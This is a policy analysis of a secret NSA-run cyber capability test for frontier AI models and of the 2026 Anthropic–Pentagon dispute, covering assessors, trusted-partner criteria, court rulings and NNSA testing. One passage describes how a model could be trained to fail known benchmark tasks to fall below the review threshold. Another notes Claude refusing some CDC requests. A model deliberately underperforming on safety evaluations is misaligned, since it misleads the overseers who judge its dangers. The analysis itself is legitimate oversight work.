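In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it. She argues that the framework is less credible because nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch mistakes.

Mistakes are likely near the threshold even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and the threshold is 50 correct answers. A model that solves 45% of such tasks on average has about an 18% chance of reaching 50 on a single run. An outside reviewer could recommend a longer test or a second run for close results, but a developer that receives only the verdict cannot tell that its result was close.

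Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are research organisations that work for government agencies under long-term contracts. She suggests four:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center;
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing;
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory;
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

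Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do in FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services.

Liu acknowledges that another assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. But if an assessor took ten days to check each result, it would use up a third of the 30-day review period. The NSA could avoid most of this delay by having a centre check the benchmark and threshold in advance and review only close or disputed verdicts.

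The centres would be more independent of the AI industry than of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors and already pays for much of their work. A centre might hesitate to tell such an important customer that its test is poor. It could still catch technical errors, which is much better than having no check, but it would be a weaker safeguard against political pressure. It would help if the centre reported its findings to Congress as well as the department.

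Bearman suggests letting more qualified outside evaluators do the work, because the government may not keep up with the number of new models. These evaluators could add capacity and new ideas, but many would need clearances to see the benchmark. CNN also reported that administration officials disagree about which agency should do the testing. Some want to route it through the NSA, while others consider CAISI the only agency with the right staff.

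### Who counts as a trusted partner

Trump set no criteria for trusted partners beyond their purpose of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. The idea behind early access is sensible, because a water company could use a powerful model to find and fix flaws in its systems before criminals get the same model.

Early access is also commercially valuable. A bank that gets a new model before its competitor may have safer systems and better products for several months. Ropes & Gray warns that the framework could create a tier of favoured companies. Without published criteria, a bank that missed out cannot tell whether it failed a security requirement, applied too late or lacked political connections.

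Liu wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria based on what an organisation does. For example, officials could require that a partner run an essential service, have staff who can use the model safely, and report the flaws the model finds. A rural hospital might meet the first requirement but not the second, even though hospitals are among the organisations Trump wanted to help. Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues that such organisations also need tools and technical staff, because a powerful model alone will not make them safer.

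Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign governments could become trusted partners. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that it was also unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If the framework delayed UK AISI's access to American models until after the American review, the institute would have less time to test them. If it barred access, developers and the public would lose a valuable outside check.

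### Arguments for and against a secret threshold

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights views the order more favourably than most critics do. Its *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a government benchmark that can measure when a model becomes dangerous is a better basis for oversight than President Biden's 2023 order. Such a benchmark could be useful even if its contents stayed secret.

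One reason to keep the tasks secret is that a developer that wanted to avoid review could train its model to fail them. With most benchmarks, the worry is that a company will train its model to score too high. If the NSA published 200 tasks, the developer could train the model to refuse or bungle those 200, which would put it below the threshold even though it remained just as good at similar tasks.

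The tasks and threshold could also reveal what the government knows. A realistic task might use a software flaw that the NSA has found but the software's maker has not fixed, and publishing the task would reveal the flaw. Even a general threshold could help foreign hackers. If officials announced that they worry only about models that can break into a certain kind of network, hackers might conclude that those networks are poorly defended or that the government is not watching for simpler attacks.

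Critics compare the order with other safety regulation. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* points out that the government evaluates drugs and vehicles using some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that outsiders can later review. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the order with the European Union's AI Act, which has public criteria for classifying AI systems.

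The comparison with cars is weak for the tasks themselves, because a car designed to do well in a published crash test is usually safer in real crashes too, whereas a model trained to fail 200 known tasks is no less dangerous. The comparison is much stronger for the general criteria. Officials could keep the tasks and exact scores secret but describe in a few sentences what a covered model can do, just as OpenAI publishes definitions of its "High" and "Critical" capability levels.

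Neither argument for secrecy justifies withholding the framework, because reading its confidentiality rules would not help a developer cheat on a test, and a hacker would learn little about American defences from its criteria for choosing a trusted partner. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision "baffling". Officials may not have much to publish; a columnist at Semafor suspects that the government does not yet have a finished method.

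If the method is still unfinished, outside experts could help improve it. The NSA could publish old tasks once it had replaced them and software makers had fixed any flaws the tasks exploited. Researchers could then check whether the old tasks resembled real attacks and whether the scoring was sound, though they would have to assume that the current tasks were of similar quality.

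## How the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon affected government access and testing

Anthropic and the US government shared information about weapons risks voluntarily, so either side could stop. In February 2026 they fell out over a separate question, how the military could use Claude. Within days NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency that had tested Claude and helped build the nuclear classifier, ordered Anthropic to stop work. But by April the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's newest model.

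### The contract terms

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the terms the Defense Department had accepted. The department could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, which the commercial terms did not allow. It could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

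Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It offered to help the department switch suppliers if they could not agree. According to KIOS's *OpenAI announces Pentagon deal after Trump bans Anthropic* (2026), the company also said that, to its knowledge, its two restrictions had never affected a government mission.

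The Pentagon held that the law should limit how the military uses a product, and that the supplier should not add its own limits. A defence official said the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" (Manson and Eastland, *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it’s deemed firm a supply-chain risk*). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued that Anthropic builds its policy preferences into the model and that troops could end up with ineffective weapons (The Hans India, *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*).

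Commanders have good reason to worry about a tool that might refuse a request during an operation. But the two disputed restrictions were only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see what the department asked Claude, though Claude's training could still lead it to refuse some requests.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

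### What the supply chain risk label covers

The Pentagon can exclude a supplier's products from sensitive systems by designating the supplier a supply chain risk. It normally uses this power against companies tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws in March 2026, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

| Measure | Who had to stop | Status in late November 2026 |
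|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Every federal agency | A California court barred most of the agencies it considered from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's post on X | Any company that works with the military, in all its dealings with Anthropic | The California court struck it down |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Suppliers of the Pentagon's national security systems | The California court struck it down |
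| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it | In force |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the administration had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She noted that Michael had written to Anthropic the day after the formal designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already running on Pentagon systems.

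The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. had refused in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation 2–1. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's views on AI regulation, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

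In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

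The September ruling could also affect how developers design safeguards. The majority noted that Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users. In 2025, for example, it refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the commercial version. Staff at a public health agency have good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, and a filter against biological weapons might block their questions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court counted refusals against Anthropic even though the company later resolved the problems. A developer can reduce this risk by giving agencies a version with fewer filters, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, and keeping the stricter one for the public.

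### The National Security Agency

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model for defensive cybersecurity, and briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use it. According to news reports that month, the NSA was already using it.

Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, personally approved Anthropic as a supplier to the NSA, according to a New York Times report relayed in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. Intelligence agencies reportedly had too few of Nvidia's latest chips to run the newest models from OpenAI and others, but Anthropic's Mythos could run on older ones. The contract then being finalised barred the NSA from using the model on Americans' data and left out the "any lawful use" clause. If the report is right, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, accepted a limit on surveillance while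 the department was blacklisting Anthropic for demanding one.

TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* cites a Financial Times report that, by early June, about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt Mythos and help staff use it. The agency reportedly used the model for offensive cyber operations, but would not confirm or deny this. Engineers working there can learn a lot about what government hackers find useful in a model. However, their reported job was to improve the model for one customer, which is different from testing what a criminal could do with the public version.

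In the same month, Trump gave the NSA's director the final say in the secret cyber tests of new models. The NSA was therefore judging Anthropic's models while relying on one for its own work.

Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, a later model, around 23 June. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) linked the loss to the White House, while another version of the same news story, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026), linked it to the dispute with the Pentagon. It is unclear which parts lost access, or for how long. In August, *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026), published on a Russian security news site, reported that the NSA was still secretly testing Mythos on the networks of Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. This is weak evidence, but it is consistent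 with the NSA having lost only some of its access.

The government had by then used Mythos in other classified work. A US official said the model had found flaws in classified government systems during a red-team test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*).

### The export-control order and the Commerce Department

Ten days before the NSA's loss of access became public, the government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, not only for the foreign nationals the order covered, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. Anthropic may have done this because an online service cannot easily check every user's nationality. By early July, Axios reported that the models were available again.

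Some offices of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, had removed Claude from their computers in March. The department's testing centre, CAISI, apparently still tested an Anthropic model days before the suspension. Testing may have continued because CAISI was examining the product rather than buying it.

A developer that expects a test to lead to a forced withdrawal has a reason to submit its models late or volunteer less information. But officials can also restrict an untested model, and a good test result might persuade them not to. The June case does not show which incentive is stronger, because CAISI's findings seem to have had little influence on the decision.

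By September the two departments were publicly contradicting each other. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" and added that the company had done what the administration asked. Michael replied the next day that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, as Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*.

Michael repeated this on television on 20 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, a broader set of limits than the two restrictions in the court record. Asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said it did not use Claude for "war activities", its supply chain or anything Anthropic refuses to do. His answer does not rule out other uses, such as finding flaws in the Pentagon's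 own software.

### Did the nuclear partnership continue?

NNSA stopped Anthropic's work and told its own teams to pause any project it funded that used Anthropic's models. It is unclear whether these instructions covered the nuclear tests or the classifier. Officials need to use Claude to red-team it, but they can update a list of risk indicators without any AI model.

On 26 March Lin blocked the government from carrying out Trump's order while the case continued. In August she ruled that the Energy Department, which includes NNSA, had acted unlawfully when it ended its use of Anthropic's products. But she did not require any agency to resume work, and agencies may still end contracts for lawful reasons. The designation that remains in force applies to the Pentagon and its contractors, so it does not by itself prevent NNSA from working with Anthropic.

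Public sources do not show whether NNSA has tested a Claude model since March 2026, whether it has sent Anthropic new risk indicators, or whether the classifier is still running. Anthropic's February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 predates Trump's order. The summary of its May card for Opus 4.8 is weak evidence of what NNSA was doing, because Anthropic was already leaving nuclear evaluation to its government partner before the dispute.

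NNSA has a reason to want access to the best models. In June its head, Brandon Williams, warned that agencies working in isolation end up with slower technology that is outdated by the time a project ends, according to FedScoop. But NNSA can maintain the nuclear stockpile without testing Claude, whereas the NSA reportedly had no other way to run a comparable model on its classified networks in the short term. This may explain why the White House made an exception for the NSA. If so, a voluntary arrangement is more likely to survive a dispute when an agency needs the product for its own work than when it only tests the product for dangers.

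### What outlasts a break

Even if NNSA never resumed its work, each side would keep some of what the other had provided.

| Part of the arrangement | After a break |
|---|---|
| Risk indicators that Anthropic already has | Usable, unless NNSA can demand them back |
| Classifier already running | Usable, but increasingly out of date |
| Copy of Claude in a classified system | Works until officials remove it, but is soon an old model |
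| Red-teaming of new models | Stops |
| New risk indicators and checks on labels | Stop |
| Cleared staff | Lose access to the secrets once the work ends |

Anthropic runs the classifier without officials, so a stop-work order does not shut it down. The company can also keep correcting false alarms, but finding new dangers is harder. Suppose a later model could help with a step in weapons work that is not on NNSA's list, and a fifth of all concerning conversations came to be about that step. If the classifier missed all of these and still caught 94.8% of the rest, it would catch only about 76% overall. It would still score 94.8% on the old test prompts, so Anthropic would have no way of noticing the drop.

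NNSA would have a similar problem with its copy of Claude. A model does not change once it is running on a government system, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down from outside, so authorized officials could keep asking it questions. But Anthropic improves Claude by training new models, and testing the old one reveals little about what its replacement can do.

Access to classified information takes the longest to rebuild. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before approving it for Top Secret work, while Hegseth went from an ultimatum to a formal designation in about a week. It is unclear whether Anthropic still holds that approval. If NNSA's risk indicators are classified, the company may need this kind of approval just to keep them.

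The dispute could also make people less frank. Thirty-eight employees of AI companies told Lin that the government's actions could discourage professional debate about the potential for catastrophic misuse. Officials who test models rely on engineers to tell them how a model fails, and engineers may hold back if the government could use their answers against their company. The appeals court's majority did not accept that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its speech, but its ruling lets the government treat a supplier's safety restrictions as a national security risk.

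Agencies could make testing more durable by separating it from their contracts to buy AI. An agreement between NNSA and a developer could specify what each side keeps if they stop working together, and how urgent warnings about weapons risks would continue during a dispute. A president could still order the agency to stop, as Trump did, unless Congress required the tests by law. The law would also have to require developers to supply their models, because otherwise a company could refuse to take part.
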